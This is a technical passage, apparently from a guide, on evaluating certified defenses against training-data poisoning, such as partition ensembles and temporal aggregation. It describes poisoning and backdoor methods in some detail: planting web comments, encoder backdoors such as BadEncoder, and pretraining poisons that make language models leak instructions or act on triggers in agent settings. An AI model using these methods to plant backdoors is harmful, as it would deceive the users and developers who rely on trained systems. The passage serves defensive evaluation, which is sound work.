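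An attacker can also register more domains, and ten well-chosen ones exceed a radius of 9. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of 14,500 domains registered by attackers, gives prices of $56 to $69 as examples of expensive domains, so ten would cost less than $700 even at those prices. The study suggests that low prices let attackers buy in bulk, particularly where they can automate account creation.

### Writing to domains without owning them

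The domain is a good unit only if its owner controls what appears on it, and comment sections let other people add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting comments and passed the pages through an openly published data pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that trying to plant a comment on a random page gets it into the training data.

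To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. Graf and colleagues did not post to live sites, so spam protection they couldn't see might lower the success rate. But if the 250 surviving comments are on 250 different domains, they count as 250 units of a domain-level budget, so the developer gains nothing by hashing domains and would do better to remove comments before training.

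A domain's owner may also cooperate with the attacker. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Website operators can forward crawlers' requests to it, so one author's poison can appear under many unrelated domain names. Zhang and colleagues found its output in Common Crawl, but only from the developer's own site. They found no record there of the one independent deployment they checked. There is little evidence yet that operators forward requests this way at scale.

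### Near-duplicates

DPA merges exact copies, but a copy with one altered character is a separate item with its own hash. Levine and Feizi hash images by their pixel sum, so making one pixel one level brighter moves the image to the next part. An attacker could make 250 copies of a picture, each with one pixel one level brighter than in the last, to place one in every part, and no person would see the difference.

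Attackers often produce such variation without trying to evade anything. Souly and colleagues put random text in every poisoned document. Poison Fountain writes a new response to each request, and the 14 captures that Zhang and colleagues verified in Common Crawl were all different. Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, produced 495 different documents in 511 captures. Removing duplicates was effective only against a home-made trap that reused its pages, where 179 captures contained 55 different documents.

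A developer could try to send each family of near-copies to only one base model by clustering similar items and hashing each cluster, but ordinary clustering uses the whole dataset, which violates the rule that an item's part may depend only on the item itself. Suppose the developer puts two pages in the same cluster whenever they share most of their phrases, directly or through a chain of other pages. Cluster A is in part 17 and cluster B is in part 203. An attacker adds one page that resembles members of both, so the clusters merge and all of B moves to part 17. That one insertion has changed two base models, and a page that joins c clusters can change up to c + 1. Methods that assign items to the nearest cluster centre can be worse, because a new item may shift the centres and move items throughout the dataset.

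There are two ways to keep the proof. The developer can fix the cluster centres in advance, using data the attacker could not touch, and never update them. Or they can use a similarity hash, a fixed function that tends to give similar items the same value. Each item's part then depends only on that item. Neither method makes a cluster of near-copies the certified unit, however, because an attacker can write variants that fall on different sides of a boundary. The radius still counts data points, and the grouping only makes some cheap attacks less effective. A certificate that counts clusters needs a proven limit on how many parts one insertion can change, and the developer has to divide the radius by that limit. (Deduplication before partitioning raises the same problem, since it also compares items across the whole dataset.)

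### Contributors, clients and groups of records

For data from users or contractors, the developer can assign examples to parts by hashing the contributor's identifier. Ghitu and Wicker count individual training examples instead, and their median result for tool calls covers up to 248 poisoned examples out of 50,000. If 100 contractors had written 500 examples each, one dishonest contractor could poison 500 examples and exceed that guarantee. Hashing by contractor would fill at most 100 parts, but a unanimous vote among 100 models would have a radius of about 50 contractors.

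Counting poison by contributor is useful only if identities are hard to get. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) notes that an attacker can inject data into a system trained on user data by creating an account. If an account requires only an email address, a radius of nine accounts is no better than a radius of nine images. Requiring a signed contract or a verified payment method makes accounts harder to get.

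In federated learning, many clients (phones or hospitals, for example) train on their own data and send model updates to a server. The server can assign clients to groups by identifier, train one model per group and take a vote. The radius is then measured in clients, and a malicious client may send any update. The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls few clients, but an attacker might instead put a little poison into the data of many honest ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a study in which poison spread across honest clients made up less than 10% of the training data and gave a backdoor success rate above 85%. Defenses designed for malicious clients failed to detect it. Under a client-level certificate, every client whose data contains any of the poison must be counted as poisoned.

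Differential privacy handles groups by arithmetic. It is a property of randomised training in which adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means a stricter limit. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) cites earlier work showing that this can give statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings. For a group of g records the factor is e^(gε), a result known as group privacy. If the training procedure produces a model that answers "cat" with probability p_A, and one that gives the next most likely answer with probability p_B, then changing g records cannot reverse their order as long as

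g < ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε)

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers 14 records, so it does not cover a contributor who supplied 20. The developer can instead limit each contributor's total influence during training, so that ε applies to a whole contributor, but this usually requires more noise and lowers accuracy. The guarantee also concerns probabilities over many possible training runs, so poisoning could still change the answer of the one model the developer deploys.

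### Counting time instead of poisons

If an attacker can add unlimited data at no cost, no count of points will hold. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting the attack's timing instead. Every sample has a date on which it became available for collection. Two numbers describe an attack:

- earliness = (date collection ends) − (date of the first poison) + 1
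- duration = (date of the last poison) − (date of the first poison) + 1

If collection ends in December and the attacker was active from March to May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three. During those three months, the attacker may insert or delete any number of samples.

Temporal aggregation trains one new base model each month on the latest n months of data and predicts by a vote of the latest k models. An attack with an earliness of τ months can affect only the latest τ models. The prediction is safe if, among the older k − τ models, the predicted class leads every other class by at least τ votes, or τ + 1 if the other class wins ties. With 24 models, even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against an earliness above 12 months.

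Duration is harder to certify because the attack may lie anywhere in the past. If each model trains on n months of data, an attack lasting τ months can affect τ + n − 1 consecutive models, and the winning prediction must hold whichever run of that length is affected. With n = 1, the limit for 24 models is again 12 months. With n = 12, a one-month attack can affect 12 models, and the limit falls to one month.

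Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. The test set was the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months, and each month's headlines were classified using only models trained on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly with 24 models, each trained on one month of data. The defense certified what Wang and Feizi call a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began at most 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, and against attacks that lasted at most 6 to 9 months.

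Models trained on the latest 12 months of data were slightly less accurate overall on this task than models trained on only the latest month, because the news changes. In a field where knowledge accumulates slowly, a model trained on one month of data could be much less accurate than one trained on a longer period.

The proof assumes that attackers cannot set the dates. A news site's publication system may satisfy this, but an expired domain does not, because its new owner can serve a poisoned page that carries a date from ten years ago, or replace an image whose entry in the dataset is years old. The developer should instead date each item by when they first saw its exact content. Under that rule, an attacker who vandalizes Wikipedia just before one snapshot has a duration of one month, however many articles they edit. An attacker who keeps poisoning for many months is harder to certify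 against. Poison Fountain appeared in December 2025 and was still running in August 2026, a duration of nine months, which is already near the limit of what the HuffPost experiment could certify.

### A procedure for choosing the unit

The evaluator can work from the people who can write to the data towards the unit.

1. List everyone who can change the training data, including those with indirect access, such as commenters and buyers of expired domains. Set aside any source that none of them can reach. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows how a certificate can treat data known to be clean separately from data an attacker may have altered.
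2. For each of these people, ask what a second poison costs after the first. If the answer is almost nothing, find what they would have to pay for again, such as another verified account, another domain or another month of activity. That is the candidate unit.
3. Check that the developer records the unit somewhere the attacker can't forge it. A domain name should come from the crawler's log and a contractor's identity from the payment records.
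4. Estimate how many units the attacker can afford. At $10 a domain, $1,000 buys 100 domains. An attacker with several routes into the data can use all of them, so add the units together.
5. Have the developer partition the data by that unit, retrain the base models, and measure certified accuracy at the number from step 4. A radius computed for pages can't be relabelled as a radius for domains.

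Different sources can have different units in the same ensemble. The developer might hash scraped pages by domain and purchased examples by contractor, and a radius of 9 would then cover any mixture of nine domains and contractors. If the attacker can afford 100 domains, the developer can drop the scraped pages, accept data only from domains that existed before some date, or look for a unit that costs the attacker more. The certificate does not cover that attacker until one of these changes brings the number of units they can poison within the radius.

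## Finding data that all ensemble members share

A radius of nine domains, or nine images, depends on the premise that changing one unit changes only one base model. Hashing guarantees this when the developer splits the data, but a training pipeline has other steps before and after the split. If any step reads the whole dataset and passes its result to every base model, one poisoned unit can affect all of them.

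### How a shared number reduces the radius to zero

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* gives the premise in a general form. Divide the training data into objects known to be clean and objects the attacker may change. Every part may contain all the clean objects. Each changeable object goes to a part by a rule that looks only at that object and the clean ones. Let d be the largest number of parts that one changed object can affect. The prediction then survives r changes as long as

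d × r ≤ ⌊ ( n_A − max over B ≠ A of ( n_B + t_B ) ) / 2 ⌋

The right-hand side is the ordinary DPA radius, and in DPA d is 1.

If the pipeline also computes some number s from the whole dataset and gives it to every base model, inserting one point can change s and therefore change a base model whose own part of the data is unchanged. We must then assume that all k votes may change, so d equals k. The right-hand side is never more than k/2, so the condition fails for any r above zero. For the 30-to-11 vote among 50 models, certifying against a single poison would require 50 ≤ 9. Even with a unanimous vote, it would require 50 ≤ 25.

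Training data shared between base models is a problem for a certificate only when the proof doesn't account for the sharing. In the finite aggregation defense, Wang and colleagues deliberately send each training point to several base models. In their example, each point reaches three of nine models (d = 3). A unanimous vote of nine has an ordinary radius of 4, but the general condition certifies only one change here.

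### The normalization constants in DPA's baseline

Developers usually normalize images before training by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. For DPA, Levine and Feizi adapted the training code of an earlier paper on image features. They report in a footnote that this code used the mean and standard deviation of the entire training set even when it trained on a small subset, which they call a minor error. In DPA, this would have made every base model depend on every training image, so they recomputed both values on each part of the training set.

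A developer who makes the same correction also has to apply it at test time, with each base model normalizing the test image using the constants from its own part of the data. If the deployed system normalizes the image once with pooled constants, all the base models again depend on the same constants.

The effect of one image on the pooled constants is tiny. With n images, pixel values between 0 and 1 and a mean of μ, inserting an image of average brightness x moves the mean by

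(x − μ) / (n + 1)

For 50,000 images, this is at most 0.00002, or about 1/200 of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The variance also changes by at most 0.00002, so a standard deviation of 0.25 changes by at most about 0.00004.

The certificate is still formally void, because its proof requires the other 49 base models to be identical, and nearly identical inputs do not guarantee that. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training, made two copies of a network early in the run and slightly perturbed one of them. Changing as little as a single weight reliably made the copies diverge. They perturbed weights rather than data, but a shift in the inputs changes the first weight update, so all 50 base models could plausibly end up different.

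An attacker might struggle to exploit this, because the changed networks are not necessarily worse and the attacker has little control over which votes change. Someone who knew the data, code and random seeds could try many candidate images, retraining the ensemble with each one, and submit the image that worked best. Levine and Feizi's 50-model CIFAR-10 ensemble takes about 75 minutes to train on one GPU, which allows 19 attempts a day. That might well be enough to overturn a vote of 21 to 20. Overturning 30 to 11 would need about ten models to switch from "cat" to "dog" by luck in the same run, which seems unlikely.

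An attacker can do much more damage when a feature has no upper limit. If an attacker submits one loan application with an income of 10¹² to a dataset of 50,000, the pooled mean income rises by about 20 million, and the standard deviation becomes about 10¹² / √50,000, or 4.5 billion. Two applicants whose incomes differ by 50,000 then differ by only about 0.00001 after normalization. Every base model in effect loses the income column, and the attack does not depend on luck.

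An evaluator who finds a shared statistic should therefore record that the published radius does not hold and how much harm one point could do. Clipping incomes to a fixed range would reduce the harm but would not make the certificate valid again. Computing the constants separately for each part, or fixing them in advance, would restore the certificate.

### SS-DPA shares every image on purpose

SS-DPA, the semi-supervised variant, gives all its base models the same learned features. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi first used SimCLR to train a network on all 50,000 images without their labels. SimCLR learns to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. Each base model is a linear classifier on top of those features, trained using only the labels in its own part.

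The gain over DPA is large:

| Parts (k) | DPA median radius | DPA clean accuracy | DPA, one base model | SS-DPA median radius | SS-DPA clean accuracy | SS-DPA, one base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
| 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |

(The DPA radii count insertions and deletions, and the SS-DPA radii count label flips.)

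With 1,000 parts, each base model has about 50 labelled images, which is far too few to learn what a cat looks like from scratch but enough to learn which labels go with features that already separate cats from dogs. With 50 and 250 parts, the SS-DPA medians are at or just below their upper limits of 25 and 125, so the vote is nearly unanimous on half the test images.

This is legitimate against label flips because the shared features don't depend on the labels. In the terms of the general condition, the images are clean objects, the labels are changeable objects, and d is 1.

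If the attacker can insert or alter an image, the images also become changeable objects. Every base model uses features learned from every image, so d equals k and the certified radius is zero. For the two-digit version of MNIST, Levine and Feizi used 13,007 parts with one label in each. They sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, and each base model used its single label to name the clusters. Every correctly classified test image withstood 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training set. But the certificate guarantees nothing against even one inserted image, because that image can move the cluster centres that all 13,007 models share.

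This weakness matters in practice because attacks on shared features exist. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) describes an attacker who adds poisoned images to the unlabelled data, for example at most 0.5% of it (250 images for CIFAR-10), so that a classifier later built on the features assigns poisoned inputs to a chosen class. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) cites earlier work in which such backdoors carried over from the features to later tasks. If an attack like this succeeded against SS-DPA, most or all of the base models could vote for the attacker's class, and the vote formula would return a large radius for the wrong answer.

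The newer label-flip certificates have the same limit. With 10 parts, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method certifies up to 26.5% more flips in the median than the older method does with 1,000, but it also assumes that the unlabelled data is trustworthy.

### Why developers share, and a way to avoid it

Small parts leave base models short of data, so developers have a strong reason to let the models share some. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* gives an example from Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset with seven classes. Splitting the labels into 281 parts leaves an average of four labelled nodes in each. With 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy is about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single model trained on everything.

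After the split, the method in that paper makes up the shortage by generating extra labels for each part from that part's own labels and the graph, which a label-flipping attacker cannot change. A flipped label can corrupt many generated labels, but all of them stay in one part, so d remains 1. When the attacker can also add or remove edges, the method splits the edges among the parts as well. Whether edges are safe to share depends on the threat model, so the evaluator has to redo this check whenever the threat model changes.

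### Other steps to check

Operations that handle each item separately are safe because they don't let one item affect another. For example, Levine and Feizi resized their traffic-sign images. In one experiment they also evened out the brightness within each image, which raised the median radius with 50 parts from 20 to 23. The steps below let items affect each other unless the developer changes them.

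| Shared step | Compute it per part? | Fix it in advance? | Compute it on trusted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization constants | Yes | Yes, such as dividing pixels by 255 | Yes |
| Learned features | Yes, but with little data in each part | Yes, with an encoder trained elsewhere, which the proof must then trust | Yes, with enough trusted images |
| Filling in missing values, or compressing features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
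| Near-duplicate removal | Yes | Only against a fixed list of known items | Only against a trusted collection |
| Tokenizer | Only if the models vote on labels | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of which words to use as features | Yes, if the models vote on labels | Yes | Yes |
| Quality filter | Yes, but with a weaker filter | Yes, with a fixed scorer and cut-off | Yes, with a fixed cut-off |
| Partitioning by position in a sorted list | No | Yes, by replacing it with a hash | No |
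| Hyperparameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trusted data here means data the attacker cannot reach. The set may be small, but computing a mean or training a tokenizer takes much less data than training a model.

Replacing sorted positions with a hash lowers the certified median only slightly. When Levine and Feizi tried it in SS-DPA, the CIFAR-10 median with 1,000 parts fell from 392 flips to 387, and the largest drop was on MNIST, from 645 to 606. The hash does not make SS-DPA safe against inserted images, though, because the ensemble members still share features.

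Removing near-duplicates can make many parts depend on a single item. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, planted 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image, each similar to that image but not to the others. A popular deduplication library removed the near-duplicates when the original was present and kept them when it was absent. Two datasets that differed by one image before deduplication therefore differed by 256 afterwards. Hashed into 50 parts, those 256 images would land in 49.7 parts on average, so one image would change practically every base model.

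Debenedetti and colleagues tested a differential privacy guarantee, which also assumes that changing one record affects no others. They found that training with a nominal ε of 1 had a true ε of at least 7.5. They had to plant the near-duplicates themselves, but web data already contains groups of similar pages, such as those built from one template, and a single well-chosen page might connect many of them.

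Language-model pipelines often deduplicate data from several sources together. *FLUX* (2026) passes two web crawls through one shared Bloom filter, a compact record of text fragments already seen, and discards about 34% of the data. A certified ensemble can instead deduplicate within each part. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that deduplicating each source separately leaves copies that appear in more than one source. Those copies matter for a model trained on every source, but the ensemble loses less than one might expect, because a DPA base model sees only its own part and copies elsewhere don't affect it. Even for ordinary training, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) found that none of several extra rounds of global deduplication improved on deduplicating each web snapshot separately.

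**Tokenizers and vocabularies.** A tokenizer splits text into the units a language model reads, and developers usually build its vocabulary from the most frequent strings in the training data. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) models this as a threshold, where a string enters the vocabulary if its total count is high enough. Common strings enter regardless of what any one contributor does, but one dataset can contain enough copies of a rare string to bring it above the threshold. For instance, GPT-2's vocabulary contains individual Reddit usernames, which Debenedetti and colleagues think were probably repeated often in its training data.

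If the rarest string in a vocabulary appears 5,000 times in the corpus, one page that repeats an invented word 10,000 times can add that word to the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary has a fixed size, the new word displaces another string, which changes how text is tokenized for every base model. The new entry may also renumber later ones, which changes each model's starting weights for the same words. Classifiers can use a separate vocabulary for each part of the training data, but models that vote on the next token need a common vocabulary. In that case, the developer should build it from trusted text or adopt an existing one.

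**Quality filters.** *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common design in which a classifier learns to tell a small high-quality collection from the main training data, then scores every document in the main data. The developer keeps the top-scoring fraction. This design pools data both when training the classifier and when selecting documents. One poisoned document can alter the classifier and so change every score. Even if the classifier is fixed, a new document that scores well can push another one below the cut-off.

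The second effect is provably limited, because inserting or deleting one document moves at most one other document across the cut-off and so changes at most two parts. With d = 2, the radius for the 30-to-11 vote falls from 9 to 4. A fixed cut-off score removes the effect, because each document then passes or fails independently of the others. This repairs the certificate but doesn't make the filter good at catching poison. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) found that such filters reliably remove only explicitly harmful poison.

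**Steps with a bounded effect.** Proving that one point changes a shared step's output only slightly is not enough to make the step safe for DPA. DPA's proof depends only on whether each base model's training data is identical, so a small change to every part counts as k changed parts. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) derives bounds on such changes for deduplication, filling in missing values and principal component analysis, a way of compressing features. These bounds are useful for differential privacy, where noise added in training can hide a small change, but DPA has no such noise.

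**Hyperparameters.** If a developer picks a learning rate by testing several on pooled data and two are nearly tied, one poison can change the choice and therefore every base model. Levine and Feizi avoided this for most of their MNIST settings by taking them from the earlier paper whose code they adapted. A developer who must choose among three settings can instead train an ensemble with each. If all three ensembles predict "cat", with radii of 9, 7 and 8, then "cat" is certified up to a radius of 7 whichever setting the attacker causes the developer to pick. The same method works for any shared step with a short, fixed list of possible results, though it multiplies the amount of training.

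### The one-point rerun test

Developers may not know about every shared step, especially in code they have borrowed. A direct test can find many of them:

1. Fix every random seed, sort the samples in each part, and run the pipeline twice on the same data. The two runs should produce identical files for every base model. If they don't, the evaluator cannot tell the effect of a poison from ordinary noise, and the developer has to fix that first.
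2. Insert one point into the raw data, before deduplication, filtering and tokenization.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline, including any step whose saved result the developer normally reuses.
4. Compare each base model's weights with those from the first run, byte for byte, and count the models that differ. Do the same for the settings each model uses to prepare test inputs.
5. Repeat with a deletion, and with other points.

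For DPA, adding one point should change at most one base model. It changes none when a filter discards the new point without affecting anything else. Altering an existing point may change two models. A count near k suggests that the models share a statistic, and comparing the saved output of each stage will show where the two runs first differ. Comparing votes instead of weights would miss many changes, since a base model can change and still give the same answers on the test set.

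If one document in 1,000 would change the tokenizer, 20 random insertions would miss the problem 98% of the time. The evaluator should instead pick points that are most likely to change the result of each step, such as an all-white image, an enormous number in a numeric field, a page that repeats one rare word, an item that sorts first, and an item that resembles many others. The test must also match the threat model. On SS-DPA, flipping a label should change one base model, while inserting an image will probably change all of them. If the certificate counts domains, the test should replace all of one domain's pages at once.

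When retraining every model would take too much compute, the evaluator can instead compare the files and settings that each training run reads, and retrain a few models as a check. A training script may open the full dataset itself, so the evaluator should log every file the script reads.

A high count proves that sharing exists, but tests can't rule sharing out, because an untested point might change more base models. If the largest count in the tests is 3, the developer can't divide a radius of 9 by 3 and claim a radius of 3 unless they can show, as with the top-fraction filter, that no single point can ever change more than three base models. If they can't show this, they should remove the shared step and retrain.

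## Accounting for pretrained models the certificate takes on trust

DPA's proof stays valid if any step the base models share is fixed in advance. Many developers share a step on a large scale by starting every base model from the same pretrained model. The pretrained model is then a trusted component, which the proof assumes is fixed and out of the attacker's reach. The certificate counts only changes to the training set, so tampering with the pretrained model uses none of the poisoning budget.

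### Why certified ensembles borrow models

Base models trained on little data can use features from a pretrained model, which help in the same way as SS-DPA's shared features. Jia and colleagues tried this for bagging on CIFAR-10. They trained 1,000 base models on subsamples of 100 images each, instead of their usual 500, using features from Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Certified accuracy rose significantly. They explicitly assume that the pretrained classifier is not poisoned.

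The smaller subsamples account for part of the gain. With 50,000 training images and a vote gap of 0.5, bagging's formula for modifications gives a radius of 28 for subsamples of 500 and 143 for subsamples of 100, because smaller subsamples are less likely to contain poison. Without features from a pretrained model, base models trained on so few images would be less accurate, and the vote gap would shrink.

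Hong and colleagues trust the pretrained diffusion model that cleans the training images. In some experiments they also trust a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k (a larger set of labelled photographs), which they use to initialize the classifier. In one test at a noise level of 0.25, this raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0%. They argue that the guarantee holds however the developer initializes the classifier, which is true if the attacker can't influence the initialization. But they also tried training the classifier for ten epochs on the raw, possibly poisoned images before switching to the cleaned ones. The proof doesn't cover that version, because it requires the developer to add noise to the data before any training on it.

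### Certifying what a language model writes

Ghitu and Wicker published Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) in February 2026. It extends DPA's vote counting to text generation, where requiring that the output not change at all is often too strict, because a change such as opening with "To" instead of "You" does no harm. They therefore call an output stable at a given budget if no attack within that budget can change it, and valid if no attack within that budget can turn it into a particular harmful output.

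DPA's formula already handles stability. For validity, TPA computes the fewest poisons needed to make a chosen target win, again assuming that one poison gives the attacker full control of one vote. The attacker takes votes from the leading option and gives them to the target. Once the leader is tied with the second option, the attacker takes from both, and so on down the ranking until the target catches up.

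Suppose 50 models vote on which tool a banking assistant should use, and the attacker wants it to send money:

| | Check balance | List payments | Send money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed votes | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| After 4 changes | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| After 11 changes | 17 | 16 | 17 |

Three changes are enough to make the assistant list payments instead of checking the balance, so the output is not very stable. Making it send money takes at least 11 changes, because with ten that tool would have 16 votes, and one of the other tools would have at least 17 of the remaining 34.

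An evaluator can check a validity radius directly from the votes. If the target t has v_t votes and each other option c has v_c, the radius is the smallest r for which

Σ over c ≠ t of max(0, v_c − v_t − r) ≤ r

The left side is the number of votes the attacker must remove to bring every rival down to the target's new total, and the right side is the number the attacker can move.

This check is worth doing because the formula in Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm and proof gives the target's final vote count instead of the number of votes moved. In the banking example, it gives 17 when the correct number is 11. For the 30-to-11 vote, it gives 21 for "dog", although ten poisons are enough for "dog" to win. The two numbers agree only when the target starts with no votes, so the developer has to subtract the target's original votes from the formula's result.

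In longer outputs, each token depends on the ones before it, so the models vote on one token at a time and add each winner to the text before the next vote. The certified radius of the whole passage is the smallest radius of any token in it. Voting token by token is slow because every model has to wait for the others each time. The models can instead vote on phrases of several tokens. Five-token phrases gave similar validity guarantees with about a fifth of the computation, but with much longer phrases the votes scatter because models word the same answer differently.

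### Results for tool calls and preference training

In the main experiment, all the base models start from OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use, covering 150 tools, into 500 parts. On each part they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. They also tried putting adapters in only the last three layers, which let all 500 models share the computation for the first 13.

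| Version | Median radius | Chose the right tool | Time per response on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 without fine-tuning | none | 40% | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 adapters, last three layers | 163 | 54% | about 25 seconds |
| 500 adapters, all layers | 249 | 67% | 150 seconds |

Training and deploying the ensemble took under two hours on one GPU, so the main drawback is that each response takes longer. Running the models in parallel would bring the response time back to 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware.

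How much the misprinted formula affects the median of 249 depends on how the code computes the radius. Ghitu and Wicker treat every other valid tool call as harmful. If they took the smallest radius over all of these, including tools with no votes, then on half the test prompts at least 497 of the 500 adapters agreed, and the correction would lower the median by at most two. If they considered only the runner-up, we can infer very little from the median, because the printed formula returns 250 for any 500 votes split between two tools, even 260 to 240. An evaluator should ask for the vote counts.

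A second experiment covered preference training, which teaches a model from human choices between pairs of responses. With 20 parts and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the first 6.1 tokens of a response were certified as stable against one poison, on average. The validity certificate, which rules out following a known unsafe response, lasted 20.8 tokens on average. Against nine poisons, the averages fell to 0.5 and 9.2 tokens.

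These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. All 500 adapters use the same OLMo-2 weights, and the proof does not cover an attacker who poisoned the data used to train those weights. Ghitu and Wicker limit their threat model this way and list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

A large radius can also come from the shared weights. If the adapters learned nothing, all 500 models would repeat OLMo-2's answer, the vote would be unanimous, and the certified radius would be close to 250. The certificate would be correct, because the fine-tuning data would have no effect on the answer, but all 500 votes would be the same pretrained model's answer. OLMo-2 chooses the right tool for 40% of the prompts without any fine-tuning, so some of the agreement in the real ensemble probably comes from the shared weights.

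### How a poisoned encoder produces a large radius for the wrong label

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features for another model to use. Suppose 50 base models are simple classifiers built on the same encoder, and an attacker has altered the encoder so that any image with a small white square gets the features of a truck. If the input is a photograph of a dog with a small white square on it, all 50 base models receive truck features and vote "truck", so the method reports a radius of 25, the highest possible, for the wrong label.

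The certificate is still correct, because no 25 insertions or deletions would change the answer. But the training set can be clean here, whereas in the earlier example of a large radius for a wrong answer, the attacker had to place 25 poisons in it.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how to build such an encoder. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images and one reference image of the target class, such as a truck. They fine-tune the encoder so that images with the trigger get nearly the same features as the reference image, while images without it keep their original features. The attacker never touches the data or the training of the classifiers that other people build on the encoder.

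When the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 images and the classifier labeled images from STL-10, a similar set of photographs, 99.73% of images with the trigger got the attacker's label, compared with 10.38% for a clean encoder. The attack succeeded on at least 98.9% of images with the trigger for an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, and at least 99.3% for classifiers trained on features from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. Accuracy on ordinary images usually stayed within a percentage point of the clean encoder's.

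The attack depends on the new classifier recognizing the reference image. With three truck photographs each used as the reference, the success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier misclassified the second and third. An attacker can get around this by using several references at once, and using all three gave a success rate of 99.24%. In a voting ensemble, each base model that recognizes a reference image would probably vote for the attacker's label. If 45 of 50 base models voted for that label and the other five voted for the true class, the wrong label would have a certified radius of 20. Choosing an encoder that makes the base models accurate also makes them more likely to recognize the reference and misclassify triggered inputs together.

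An attacker can also poison an encoder through its training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned images from the web. Poisoning 300 of them planted a backdoor that worked about half the time when the model classified images by comparing them with written descriptions. Three poisoned images were enough to get one chosen photograph misclassified as a chosen class 40% of the time. However, the backdoor did not always carry over to a linear classifier trained on the model's features, the arrangement many ensembles use, so poisoning the data is less certain to work than altering the weights.

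More recent attacks affect models that answer questions about images. These models often use a public encoder and keep it frozen, as the LLaVA models do with CLIP. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, altered such an encoder so that an invisible pattern on any image made the larger model describe a different picture that the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded over 99% of the time and evaded a detector designed for encoders. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack whose trigger is something already in the picture, so checking inputs for suspicious patches would not catch it, but the attacker needs full control of the training.

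### Whether later training removes the poison

A backdoor in TPA's shared model may survive even though the adapters are later trained on clean data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested heavier later training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% poisoned data, then trained them to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, even with only 0.001% poison. Another made the model repeat its private instructions. The third biased its answers toward one product over another or toward a false fact, without needing a trigger. If 500 adapters inherited a bias toward a false fact, every user who asked about it could get the false answer with a large certified radius. The fourth attack, meant to make the model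 obey harmful requests, did not survive the safety training.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the gibberish and private-instruction attacks but tested the model before any safety training, so it doesn't show whether their effects survive that training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly weakened a backdoor they had put into GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning. The same kind of training reduced another backdoor, in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, almost to zero.

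The October 2026 study by Hu and colleagues is less encouraging. Its poison consists of ordinary-looking documents that state the rule linking the trigger to the action, whereas earlier attacks imitated conversations in which an assistant misbehaves. The strongest backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. It emerged when the first stage of clean training taught the model that format, and two more clean stages barely changed its success rate. Larger models were more susceptible. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches a model how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about when to use them. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

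An evaluator therefore can't assume that 100 clean examples per adapter will remove a backdoor from the base model. Training on refusals of harmful requests might remove some backdoors, but training on ordinary tool use is unlikely to change how a model responds to a trigger that isn't in the training examples.

### Tests against certified ensembles

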